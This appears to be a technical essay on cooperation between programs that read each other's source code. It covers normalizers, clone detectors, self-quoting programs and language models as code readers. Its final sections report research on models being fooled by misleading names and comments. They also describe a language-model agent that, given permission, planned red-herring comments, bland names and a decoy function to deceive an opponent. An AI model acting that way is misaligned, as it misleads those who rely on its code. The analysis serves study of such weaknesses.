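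Proving that V5 and BASE behave alike takes a short induction, which is beyond a rule that matches one small pattern at a time. Before each pass of the loop, all the characters checked so far agree, because otherwise the function would already have returned "D". If the loop finishes, every character agrees, and since the lengths are equal, the strings are the same. If the function returns from inside the loop, the strings differ.

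A designer can add a rule for this loop. Compilers have a few such rules. LLVM, for example, can replace a loop that copies bytes with one call to a copying function. But another player might compare the characters from last to first, or use a recursive function, and each version would need its own rule.

In a general-purpose language, no set of normalization rules can correctly match every pair of programs that do the same thing. A normalizer that was both sound and complete could be used to decide whether any two programs behave alike, which no algorithm can do.

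### The semantic-equality program

Van der Hoek and colleagues wrote down the program that a complete normalizer would make possible. With the word `meaning` in place of their notation, it is:

```
IF meaning(HisProgram) == meaning(MyProgram) THEN
    DO(COOPERATE);
ELSE
    DO(DEFECT);
END-IF.
```

Here `meaning` turns a program's text into the function the program computes, which takes the submitted texts and returns an action. This program would cooperate with every rewrite of itself, including V5-style rewrites. Van der Hoek and colleagues abandoned it because no realistic programming language can provide `meaning`, and comparing the functions it returns is just as unrealistic.

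A second short program shows that the problem is more than a lack of computing power:

```
IF meaning(MyProgram) == meaning(AlwaysCooperate) THEN
    DO(DEFECT);
ELSE
    DO(COOPERATE);
END-IF.
```

Suppose a language gave its own programs a correct test of whether two programs mean the same thing. A program could then compare itself with AlwaysCooperate, always defecting if the two mean the same and always cooperating if they don't. In the first case it would behave differently from AlwaysCooperate, and in the second it would behave identically, so both cases are contradictory. No language can therefore give its own programs such a test.

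Van der Hoek and colleagues used model checking, a method for testing whether a system, typically one with finitely many states, satisfies a logical condition. Their programs check whether the opponent will cooperate, instead of whether it is the same program. To keep this manageable, they replaced the programming language with decision trees, whose branches can depend on what the other player does, even later in the game.

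An outcome is coherent if each player's move satisfies the conditions in that player's tree. If two players each cooperate exactly when the other does, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both coherent. Deciding whether a coherent outcome exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

### Languages with complete normal forms

In a sufficiently restricted language, a normalizer can be both sound and complete. A simple example is a language of Boolean conditions. Suppose the tournament works out three yes-or-no facts about each opponent, `a`, `b` and `c`, and programs can only combine them with `and`, `or` and `not`. One player cooperates if `a or (b and c)`, and another if `(a or b) and (a or c)`.

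A truth table lists the result for each of the eight combinations of facts. Both conditions give DDDCCCCC when the combinations are ordered from all false to all true. This string is a normal form. Two programs have the same string exactly when they choose the same move for every combination, so the normalizer is complete as long as every combination can occur.

Truth tables double in length with each added fact, so 30 facts need more than a billion letters. An ordered binary decision diagram is often much shorter. It asks about the facts in a fixed order and skips questions that can't change the result. For the two conditions above, it first asks about a:

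- If a is true, the move is C.
- If a is false, the diagram asks about b. If b is false, the move is D.
- If b is true, it asks about c. The move is C if c is true and D if not.

The normalizer builds the diagram by merging identical parts and deleting any question whose two answers lead to the same place. Randal Bryant proved in 1986 that each condition has exactly one such diagram for a given order of questions. Some conditions need very large diagrams whatever the order of questions.

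#### V5 as a finite automaton

A finite automaton can process texts of any length. It reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. Suppose each player's automaton reads the two normal forms together, one character from each at a time, with the shorter one padded with a special mark.

V5 then becomes an automaton with two states. It starts in "same", moves to "different" at the first pair of unequal characters, and stays there. It plays C if it ends in "same". Another player might write an automaton with three states: "same", "earlier" if the opponent's first differing character comes earlier in the alphabet, and "later" if it comes later. This automaton never leaves "earlier" or "later" once it enters them, and it plays D if it ends in either.

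A normalizer can reduce the second automaton to the first:

1. Remove any states that the automaton can never reach. Here there are none.
2. Group the remaining states by the move they lead to. This puts "same" in one group, and "earlier" and "later" in another.
3. Split a group if the same input sends two of its states to different groups, and repeat until nothing changes. Here no group splits.
4. Merge each group into one state, and number the states in the order in which the automaton can first reach them.

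For every behavior a finite automaton can have, there is only one smallest automaton, apart from the names of its states. Minimization always finds it, so every automaton that checks whether the two texts are equal has the same normal form as V5.

#### Lambda calculi that always terminate

The simply typed lambda calculus gives each function a type, which determines what arguments it accepts. A function can't be applied to itself, and every calculation finishes. The main rule replaces a function call with the function's body, with the argument filled in. For example, applying the function λz. z twice simplifies as follows:

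(λf. λx. f (f x)) (λz. z) → λx. (λz. z) ((λz. z) x) → λx. (λz. z) x → λx. x

The rule is confluent as well as terminating, so each program has one final form, apart from the names of bound variables. This makes the normalizer sound, but it may not be complete. The functions λf. λx. f x and λf. λx. f (f (f x)) have different final forms. But if x and the results can only be C or D, the two functions behave alike. In that case, f can only return the move unchanged, exchange C and D, always return C, or always return D, and applying any of these three times gives the same result as applying it once. Replacing each program with a table of its results for the four functions and two moves would give both programs the same form.

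A complete normalizer may be impossible even if every program terminates. The program that repaired Nakayama's proof always finishes because it runs an arbitrary program for only a limited number of steps, but no algorithm can decide in general whether it behaves like a true recognizer. Such programs can be written in a language whose only loops are `for` loops over texts.

#### What players would lose

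When the only fact a program in the Boolean language can test is whether the normal forms match, it has four possible behaviors. Each can be written as two letters, the first for its move if they match and the second for its move if they don't. CC always cooperates, CD is CliqueBot, DC is V2-SWAP and DD always defects. Two players who both choose CliqueBot will always match, however they write the condition.

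However, programs in this language can't simulate their opponents or search for proofs, so players can't write FairBot. Players can't write their own normalizers either, and their programs can respond only to the facts that the organizer supplies.

Adding facts allows more strategies but also gives players more ways to differ. Two facts allow 16 behaviors, and three allow 256. Suppose the second fact is whether the opponent cooperates with everyone. One CliqueBot might cooperate with such opponents while another exploits them. Because their behavior differs, a sound normalizer must give them different normal forms, so they defect against each other.

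### How often students' programs match

Programming courses show how much independently written programs vary, because thousands of students write the same short function. *Syntactic and Functional Variability of a Million Code Submissions* (Huang, Piech and colleagues, 2013) studied 1,008,764 submissions to 42 assignments in Stanford's online machine learning course of 2011. The submissions averaged only about 16 lines but had more than half a million different syntax trees, so each tree occurred at most about twice on average.

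The total includes wrong answers and repeated attempts by the same student, but the programs' behavior varied much less than their syntax trees. For a task that asked for a 5 × 5 identity matrix, 32,876 submissions produced 218 different test results. In almost all assignments, the 50 most common test results covered at least 90% of students. In one assignment on linear regression, the 30 most common syntax trees covered less than 16% of students.

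Tree edit distance was also of limited use in finding programs that behave alike. Two programs within about 10 edits of each other usually gave the same test results. Beyond that, the distance was a poor indicator of whether the results agreed.

#### Canonical forms in a programming tutor

Rivers and Koedinger built a normalizer for a tutoring program that gives students hints. It numbers the variables, computes constants, deletes unused code, moves the bodies of helper functions into the main function and sorts operands. It also has rules for habits common among beginners. For example, it turns this code into `return x < 0`:

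```python
if x < 0:
    return True
else:
    return False
```

*Automatic Generation of Programming Feedback* (Rivers and Koedinger, 2013) describes an early test on final submissions in which normalization reduced the number of distinct programs by slightly over half for the average problem. Every problem still had many programs that matched no others.

*Data-Driven Hint Generation in Vast Solution Spaces* (Rivers and Koedinger, 2015) gives more detailed results for 585 versions of programs that 15 students wrote for 15 short exercises. Standardizing layout and comments reduced the number of distinct versions by 19.3%, and applying all the rules reduced it by 39.6%. With all the rules applied, the reduction was 60% for correct programs and 26% for programs that ran but gave wrong answers, since there are more ways to be wrong. These versions include successive drafts by the same student,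 so the figures don't directly measure how likely two students' programs are to match.

Among correct programs, the reduction ranged from 93% for the exercise `isNegative` to 10% for `onlyTwoTrue`, which tends to need a complicated Boolean expression. If the inputs to `onlyTwoTrue` are all truth values, comparing truth tables would merge every correct solution.

The researchers also measured each rule's contribution by removing one rule at a time. The rule that turns `if` statements into Boolean expressions mattered most for correct programs, where removing it made the reduction 44% smaller. Deleting unused code and sorting operands each accounted for 27%. Six other rules had no effect on these exercises.

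Some of the rules are sound only for certain types. One replaces `if x == True` with `if x`, which is safe if `x` is a Boolean. But if `x` is 2, Python treats it as true in `if x` and evaluates `x == True` as false. The tutor gets the types of a function's parameters from the teacher, and a tournament organizer could also supply them.

#### OverCode

*OverCode* (Glassman, Scott and colleagues, 2015) groups correct solutions so that teachers can read one from each group. It standardizes the layout, runs each program on one test case and records the values that each variable takes. Variables with the same sequence of values get the same name across programs. OverCode then groups programs that contain the same set of lines, in any order.

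The researchers tested it on three Python exercises from a 2012 online course. The first is to compute a power of a number by repeated multiplication, the second to give the letters guessed so far in a game of hangman, and the third to compute the derivative of a polynomial.

| Exercise | Correct solutions | Groups | Solutions alone in their group | Largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 3,875 | 862 | 684 | 1,534 |
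| Hangman | 1,118 | 552 | 452 | 97 |
| Derivative | 1,433 | 1,109 | 959 | 22 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how often two randomly chosen correct solutions would match. For the power exercise, the probability is between 17% and 20%, mostly because of the largest group. For hangman it is at most about 5%, and for the derivative it is below 1%.

Adding one rewriting rule can make many more programs match. OverCode lets teachers add rules, and one that replaces `result = base * result` with `result *= base` reduced the number of groups in the power exercise from 862 to 814. It also merged the two largest groups into one of 1,908 solutions, which raises the chance of a match to at least 24%.

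OverCode is unsuitable for a program game because it relies on a single test run and ignores the order of lines. Consider this CliqueBot:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    move = "D"
    if norm(theirs) == norm(mine):
        move = "D"
        move = "C"
    return move
```

If the test run uses two texts that don't match, Python never runs the two lines inside the `if`. A player can swap those lines to make the program always defect. The recorded values and the set of lines stay the same, so OverCode would group the defector with the CliqueBot. This doesn't matter to a teacher, who wants to see typical solutions and has already tested all of them.

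### How often a language model writes the same program

Players could ask a language model to write their entries. Two players who use the same model and prompt might hope to get the same program, especially at temperature 0, where the model chooses the most likely next piece of text instead of picking at random.

In the *Code Roulette* (2025) experiments, sending each prompt five times at this setting produced nearly identical code. Small changes to the prompt made the programs less similar, though replacing words with synonyms had a weaker effect. Players would therefore do best to agree on the exact prompt.

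Exact matching can fail even when programs are nearly identical. In an experiment in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a priority queue, a data structure that returns its most urgent item first. At temperature 0, it produced between 6 and 11 different programs in each set of runs. All were correct, and they differed only in variable names, comments and organization. If the variants were equally common, two runs would produce identical text between 1 time in 6 and 1 time in 11. A normalizer could remove the differences in comments and local names, but perhaps not those in organization.

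*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that setting a model's temperature to 0 rarely guarantees the same output each time. Providers sometimes change their systems without notice, and even a model run on a researcher's own computer can give different answers with the same settings.

Most other measurements give average similarity instead of the share of programs that match:

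- *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses CodeBLEU, a score based on shared text, syntax and data flow. Programs by the same model scored between 0.67 for Qwen2.5 and 0.88 for Gemma3 on average, and programs by different models were less alike. Using the same style of prompt raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.03.
- Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring LLM Code Generation Stability via Structural Entropy*, had three small models write five Python programs for each prompt. They compared how often small pieces of syntax tree occurred in each program. The similarity was 0.94 to 0.95 for structure alone, and 0.90 to 0.92 when names and literals counted too. A measure based on tree edit distance gave only 0.76 to 0.79.
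- Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, found average text similarities of 0.22 to 0.42 on three sets of tasks, although the structure of the programs was much more similar.

These results suggest that standardizing names would help, since names vary more than structure. But we can't tell how often two programs match from an average of 0.88, which could come from a mixture of identical and very different programs or from programs that all differ slightly. A more direct test would be to have a model write BASE from a description 100 times, normalize the results and count the programs in each class.

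Models may also write programs that behave differently. Song and colleagues report that, in one case, the ChatGPT study found no identical test outputs across runs for 75.8% of the tasks. A sound normalizer can't reduce such programs to the same form, so players would have to test whether the model had written the strategy they agreed on.

### Learned clone detectors

Researchers can train a model to detect type 4 clones, instead of writing rules, by using pairs of programs that people have labeled as clones or non-clones. In Svajlenko and Roy's survey, which covers work up to 2017, few tools looked for type 4 clones, and those did poorly. Researchers have often reported F1 scores above 0.9 for later detectors on BigCloneBench, a large collection of labeled Java code. The F1 score combines the share of real clones that a detector finds with the share of its reports that are correct.

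Those scores are hard to trust because many of the labels are wrong. In 2025, Jens Krinke and Chaiyong Ragkhitwetsagul checked a random sample of 406 pairs from the part of BigCloneBench with the least similar clones and found that 93% of the pairs didn't have similar functionality. A detector can do well on such data by learning how the collection was labeled, without learning to recognize programs that behave alike.

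General-purpose language models can also judge whether two programs are clones, but they may answer differently when asked again. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Based Code Clone Detection* (2025) asked each model the same question five times. o3-mini was consistent with every prompt, while Mistral typically repeated its first answer less than 80% of the time with one of the prompts. As with equality saturation under a time limit, the tournament would have to run each comparison once and share the answer.

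#### When a probable match is good enough

Even with a shared answer, a probable match doesn't guarantee soundness. Suppose the detector matches two honest entries with probability r, and an honest entry with a particular defector with probability q. With the traditional payoffs, two honest players each get 3 after a match and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 2r on average. A player who switches to the defector gets 5 after a match and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4q on average. Switching therefore gives the player a higher average payoff if q is more than half of r.

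If r is 0.9, for example, the detector can accept a defector up to 45% of the time without making defection profitable. This limit is generous, but it applies to every defector a player could submit. Benchmarks measure average performance on ordinary code, while a player needs only one defector that the detector reliably accepts.

Players can search for such a program before the tournament. If a detector always gives the same answer for the same pair of programs and wrongly accepts one in every 1,000 defectors, a player who tries 5,000 random defectors has a better than 99% chance of finding one the detector accepts. That program passes every time, so q is 1.

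A learned detector is safer when used to find candidates. It could flag V5 as a possible clone of BASE, and a person or a proof checker could then verify the induction argument before the organizer adds a rule.

### Programs in different languages

Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that two matching programs defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. A normalizer for a single language can't help, because it can't parse the other program.

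A shared intermediate representation solves part of this problem. Compilers for C, C++ and Rust can all produce LLVM code. If each player's program calls the tournament's `same` function and returns one of two letters, the C, C++ and Rust versions could all reduce to the short `select` form from the section on compilers.

The versions are less likely to match if they use their own languages' libraries. A C++ program and a Rust program may call different functions to compare strings, so the normalizer has to treat those functions as equivalent. Python's standard implementation doesn't produce LLVM code, so Python programs would need a separate translator.

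Languages that compile to the same representation may also handle unusual inputs differently. Java and Kotlin both compile to Java bytecode, but Kotlin's compiler often adds a check that stops the program if an argument is null, while a Java version without the check might continue. A sound normalizer can delete the check only if the tournament guarantees that neither text is null.

The translators must be correct too, unless the tournament runs the translated code that it compared.

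Critch avoids translating programs into a common form by using a version of FairBot that considers only proofs up to a set length. Critch proved that two such programs cooperate, even if their source code differs, provided that their length limits are high enough and the proof system meets certain conditions.

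## Programs that quote or read source text

BASE receives its own source code as the input `mine`. Howard's self-recognizing program receives only the opponent's source, so it has to contain a copy of its own source. A player who changes that program's layout must then change both the code and the copy.

### Howard's DATA lines

Howard first explains the trick in English. A set of instructions tells the reader to check that a proposed text starts with a certain passage and continues with the same passage in quotation marks. The instructions end with that passage in quotation marks, so the only text that passes the check is the instructions themselves.

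The BASIC program works the same way. Lines 10 to 180 are the code. Lines 190 to 360 are `DATA` lines, which BASIC doesn't execute but stores as strings for the program to read. Each one repeats a line of the code, for example:

```basic
170 PRINT "Same Program"
350 DATA PRINT "Same Program"
```

The program goes through its data twice. On the first pass, it puts a line number before each string and compares the result with the opponent's code. On the second, it also inserts the word `DATA` and compares the result with the opponent's `DATA` lines. It then checks that the last line is `370 END`. One copy of the code is therefore enough to rebuild all 37 lines.

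The program accepts whatever text its `DATA` lines describe, and this may not be its own text. Suppose that a player types an extra space after `PRINT`, and that a program plays C if it finds a match:

| Version | Extra space | Cooperates only with |
|---|---|---|
| H | none | H |
| H-CODE | line 170 | H |
| H-DATA | line 350 | H-BOTH |
| H-BOTH | lines 170 and 350 | H-BOTH |

H-BOTH is the new type in Howard's objection. H-CODE does worse because it still checks for the old text, so it cooperates with H, while H defects because H-CODE's text does not match. With the traditional payoffs, H gets 5 and H-CODE gets 0. Two copies of H-CODE defect against each other. A single typing error is therefore enough to produce a concrete case of Nakayama's self-sacrificing program.

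The position of the extra space also matters. BASIC strips blanks from the start of a `DATA` string, so a space added directly after the word `DATA` doesn't change the program's data. The program with that space accepts H but not itself, like H-CODE.

### Normalizing the quoted copy

Now suppose that each of the four versions rebuilds a text from its `DATA` lines, normalizes it, and compares the result with the normal form of the opponent's text. A layout normalizer removes the extra space from line 170 but keeps the one in line 350, because that space is inside a string. H and H-CODE then match each other, as do H-DATA and H-BOTH, and H-CODE now matches itself. But H and H-BOTH still defect against each other.

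Stronger normalizers have the same problem. If a player renames a variable in both the code and its quoted copy, numbering the variables makes the code identical to the original again, but the strings still differ in the variable's name.

The simplest remedy is to give each program its own source as an input, as the tournament in the test set does. An extra space then occurs only where the normalizer can remove it. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments, every program received both players' code. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* assumes the same setup, but adds that the results also hold without it if players write quines, which are programs that can reproduce their own source.

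The other remedy is to normalize the copy along with the code. This Python quine shows why that is harder:

```python
def play(theirs):
    q = 'def play(theirs):\n    q = %r\n    return "DC"[norm(theirs) == norm(q %% q)]\n'
    return "DC"[norm(theirs) == norm(q % q)]
```

The expression `q % q` replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of `q` and `%%` with `%`, which gives the full text of the file. The last line returns "C" if the normal forms match and "D" otherwise. But a Python parser would reject the string `q` itself because of `%r` and `%%`, so the normalizer would need to account for how this particular program rebuilds its source.

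It also has to tell a copy from an ordinary string. Suppose that it normalizes every string that parses as code:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    return "C" if len("x=1") == 3 else "D"
```

This program cooperates. If a player changes the string to `"x = 1"`, its length becomes 5 and the program defects, but both versions now have the same normal form.

Even a genuine copy of a program's own source isn't always safe to normalize. In Howard's original design, which compares raw lines, H and H-BOTH accept different texts, so a sound normalizer must give them different normal forms. It may give such a pair the same form only if it can show that each program uses its copy solely to rebuild its source and pass the result to `norm`.

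Ignoring the copies would be worse, because a player could keep H's code and fill the `DATA` lines with other text. That program never recognizes H, so it defects. If the normalizer drops `DATA` lines, H finds a match and cooperates, and the player gets 5. Counting stored data as part of a program, as Howard does, prevents this.

Quoted copies also complicate the advice to run the same text that the tournament compared. If the organizer normalizes the layout of every entry before the games, the copy inside a raw-text program such as H still has the old layout, so two copies of H would defect against each other. A player can avoid this by submitting a file already in normal form.

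### Details that opponents read

A renamed variable doesn't change what a program does with its inputs, but it can change what an opponent does after reading the program. This program, NAMECHECK, looks for a particular name in the opponent's text:

```python
def play(theirs, mine):
    return "C" if "theirs" in theirs else "D"
```

BASE uses that name and V2 doesn't, so NAMECHECK cooperates with BASE and defects against V2. Both defect against NAMECHECK, because its normal form differs from theirs. BASE therefore gets 5 and V2 gets 1, even though the normalizer gives them the same normal form.

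Glass calls a strategy extensional if it treats behaviorally equivalent opponents alike. An intensional strategy, like NAMECHECK, reacts to features that don't affect the opponent's behavior, such as style, labels or a secret keyword.

BASE and V2 still form an equilibrium, because that depends only on how those two programs respond when the other player switches to a different program. But in a tournament with many opponents, the choice of variable names can affect a player's total score.

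The organizer can prevent this by giving every program normal forms instead of raw texts. Let X(s, t) be the letter that program X returns when the opponent's text is s and its own text is t. Against an opponent Y, X then plays X(N(Y), N(X)), where N is the normalizer. Suppose N is sound and X and X′ have the same normal form.

- Y receives the same text from both, so it plays Y(N(X), N(Y)) against either one.
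- X and X′ receive the same two texts when they face Y. Since N is sound, they return the same letter.

X and X′ are therefore behaviorally equivalent in Glass's sense, whichever other programs are in the tournament. NAMECHECK now defects against both BASE and V2 because neither program's normal form contains the word `theirs`.

If one program still reads raw text, the first of these guarantees fails for that program, and it can again treat BASE and V2 differently. Duclaux and colleagues' framework covers such mixed cases. A "transparency map" specifies what one player's program learns about each possible opponent, and the two players can have different maps. Giving programs normal forms corresponds to using a map that provides the same information about every program in a class.

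Even with normal forms, a program can still react to differences that the normalizer keeps. Two players could agree to include V3's line `spare = 0` as a secret signal, and any normalizer that doesn't delete unused assignments would leave it in. No sound normalizer is complete, so some such differences always remain.

### Language models as readers

A language model that reads the opponent's source might behave a little like NAMECHECK, though few players would write NAMECHECK on purpose. Glass uses such a model to run a game in which one player reads another's strategy, written in ordinary English, and then decides whether to share money with that player. Glass calls a strategy legible if others' classification of it fits its behavior. In this game, receiving one share makes up for giving about five, so players lose more when others misread them than when they misread others.

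Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured how well models read strategies written as code. Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model reads the source and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers got the correct answers by running the strategies.

They tested each strategy in its original form and in two altered versions. For the "masked" version, they removed the comments and docstrings and replaced the class names, which can reveal the strategy. For the "obfuscated" version, they also scrambled the names of all functions, variables and parameters. The table gives the accuracy of five of the models when asked for an immediate yes or no, although o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

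| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | 68.5% | 66.4% | 49.8% |

With full renaming, o4-mini gave about eight fewer correct answers out of 239. Qwen 2.5 Coder gave about 45 fewer, which left it no better than chance. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 75.9%.

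These figures may understate the effect of names. The prompt for the obfuscated version warned the models that the names were meaningless, but an opponent in a real game would give no such warning. Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. If renaming turns ten of a model's wrong answers right and ten of its right answers wrong, its score is unchanged, but it would treat 20 players differently.

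The models in the table date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. Later studies used other tasks, and their results vary a great deal:

- Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked models to predict a program's output. Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers, lowered Qwen3-Coder's accuracy from 92.6% to 83.7% on one set of programs. Names made of characters that look alike lowered DeepSeek-V3's from 90.0% to 69.3%.
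- Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, replaced all names with common but irrelevant ones. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy in predicting outputs barely changed, from 99.2% to 98.4%, but GPT-5.2's fell from 99.2% to 75.8%.
- Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, gave security puzzles to models that could run code and use other tools. The models, all released between June and December 2025, solved 98.0% of the original puzzles and 97.3% after renaming.

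GPT-5.2's drop in accuracy may have little to do with names. Spiess and colleagues also gave the model the original programs with a longer prompt that mentioned types and errors, and its accuracy was again about 76%. One possible explanation is that the model did unusually well on the benchmark in its familiar form.

Le and colleagues found some direct evidence that names help models recall answers. They changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs changed too, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. On one set of programs, Llama 4 Maverick gave the old output nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. A model might similarly recognize a famous strategy by its name and overlook a change a player has made to it.

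Honarvar and colleagues' results are the most reassuring, but their models could run the programs and so depended less on reading them. Some of the puzzles required only running a file. Names also mattered more in cluttered code. The models solved 64.0% of the puzzles after the researchers inserted useless loops, conditions, functions and comments together, and 55.7% when the researchers also changed the names. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) reports that renaming hurt performance more than the other obfuscations it tested.

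The direction of a model's errors matters to a player as well as their number. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) replaced the names in programs with names from unrelated code. The models' answers often shifted toward what the new names suggested, and neither changes to the prompt nor further training removed the effect. The researchers tested mostly older models, including GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini. If current models still have this tendency, a player could choose names that make a defecting program look cooperative.

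Giving every model normalized source removes that opportunity, but it also removes accurate names that help a model understand the code. Variants of a program would then be treated the same way, though that treatment might be wrong. As with learned clone detectors, the tournament should query the model once for each pair of normal forms and reuse the answer.

### Misleading comments

Comments give a dishonest player even more freedom than names do. *CodeCrash* (2025), a benchmark of misleading text in code, includes false comments, such as a note that a variable "is defined but does not affect any logic or output". A player could put that comment next to the line that makes a program defect.

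Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner saw a language model plan something similar. They told some of their agents, which wrote a new program for each match, that they could mislead the opponent through the code's logic or presentation. One of these agents played the Coin Game, in which two players compete for colored coins on a small grid. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, but to describe this method in a comment as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". It also planned to add "red-herring comments", give bland names to the functions that did the prediction, and include a decoy function that looked like a simple rule.

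The finished program kept the bland name `score_after` but had neither the comments nor the decoy. The comments may have been missing because the instructions for turning plans into code told the model not to write any. The example shows that a model may think of this kind of deception, but not whether it would have fooled anyone. Overall, the agents with permission to deceive didn't score much better than their opponents.

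A normalizer that drops comments and replaces local names with numbered ones would have removed the planned comments and `score_after`. But the plan also gave the decoy a docstring, `"""Looks like a standard greedy rule"""`, which a sound normalizer may have to keep. Ordinary strings present the same problem. A player could put a message to the reader, such as "this program always cooperates", in a string and use the string's length in a calculation so that the normalizer can't delete it as unused.
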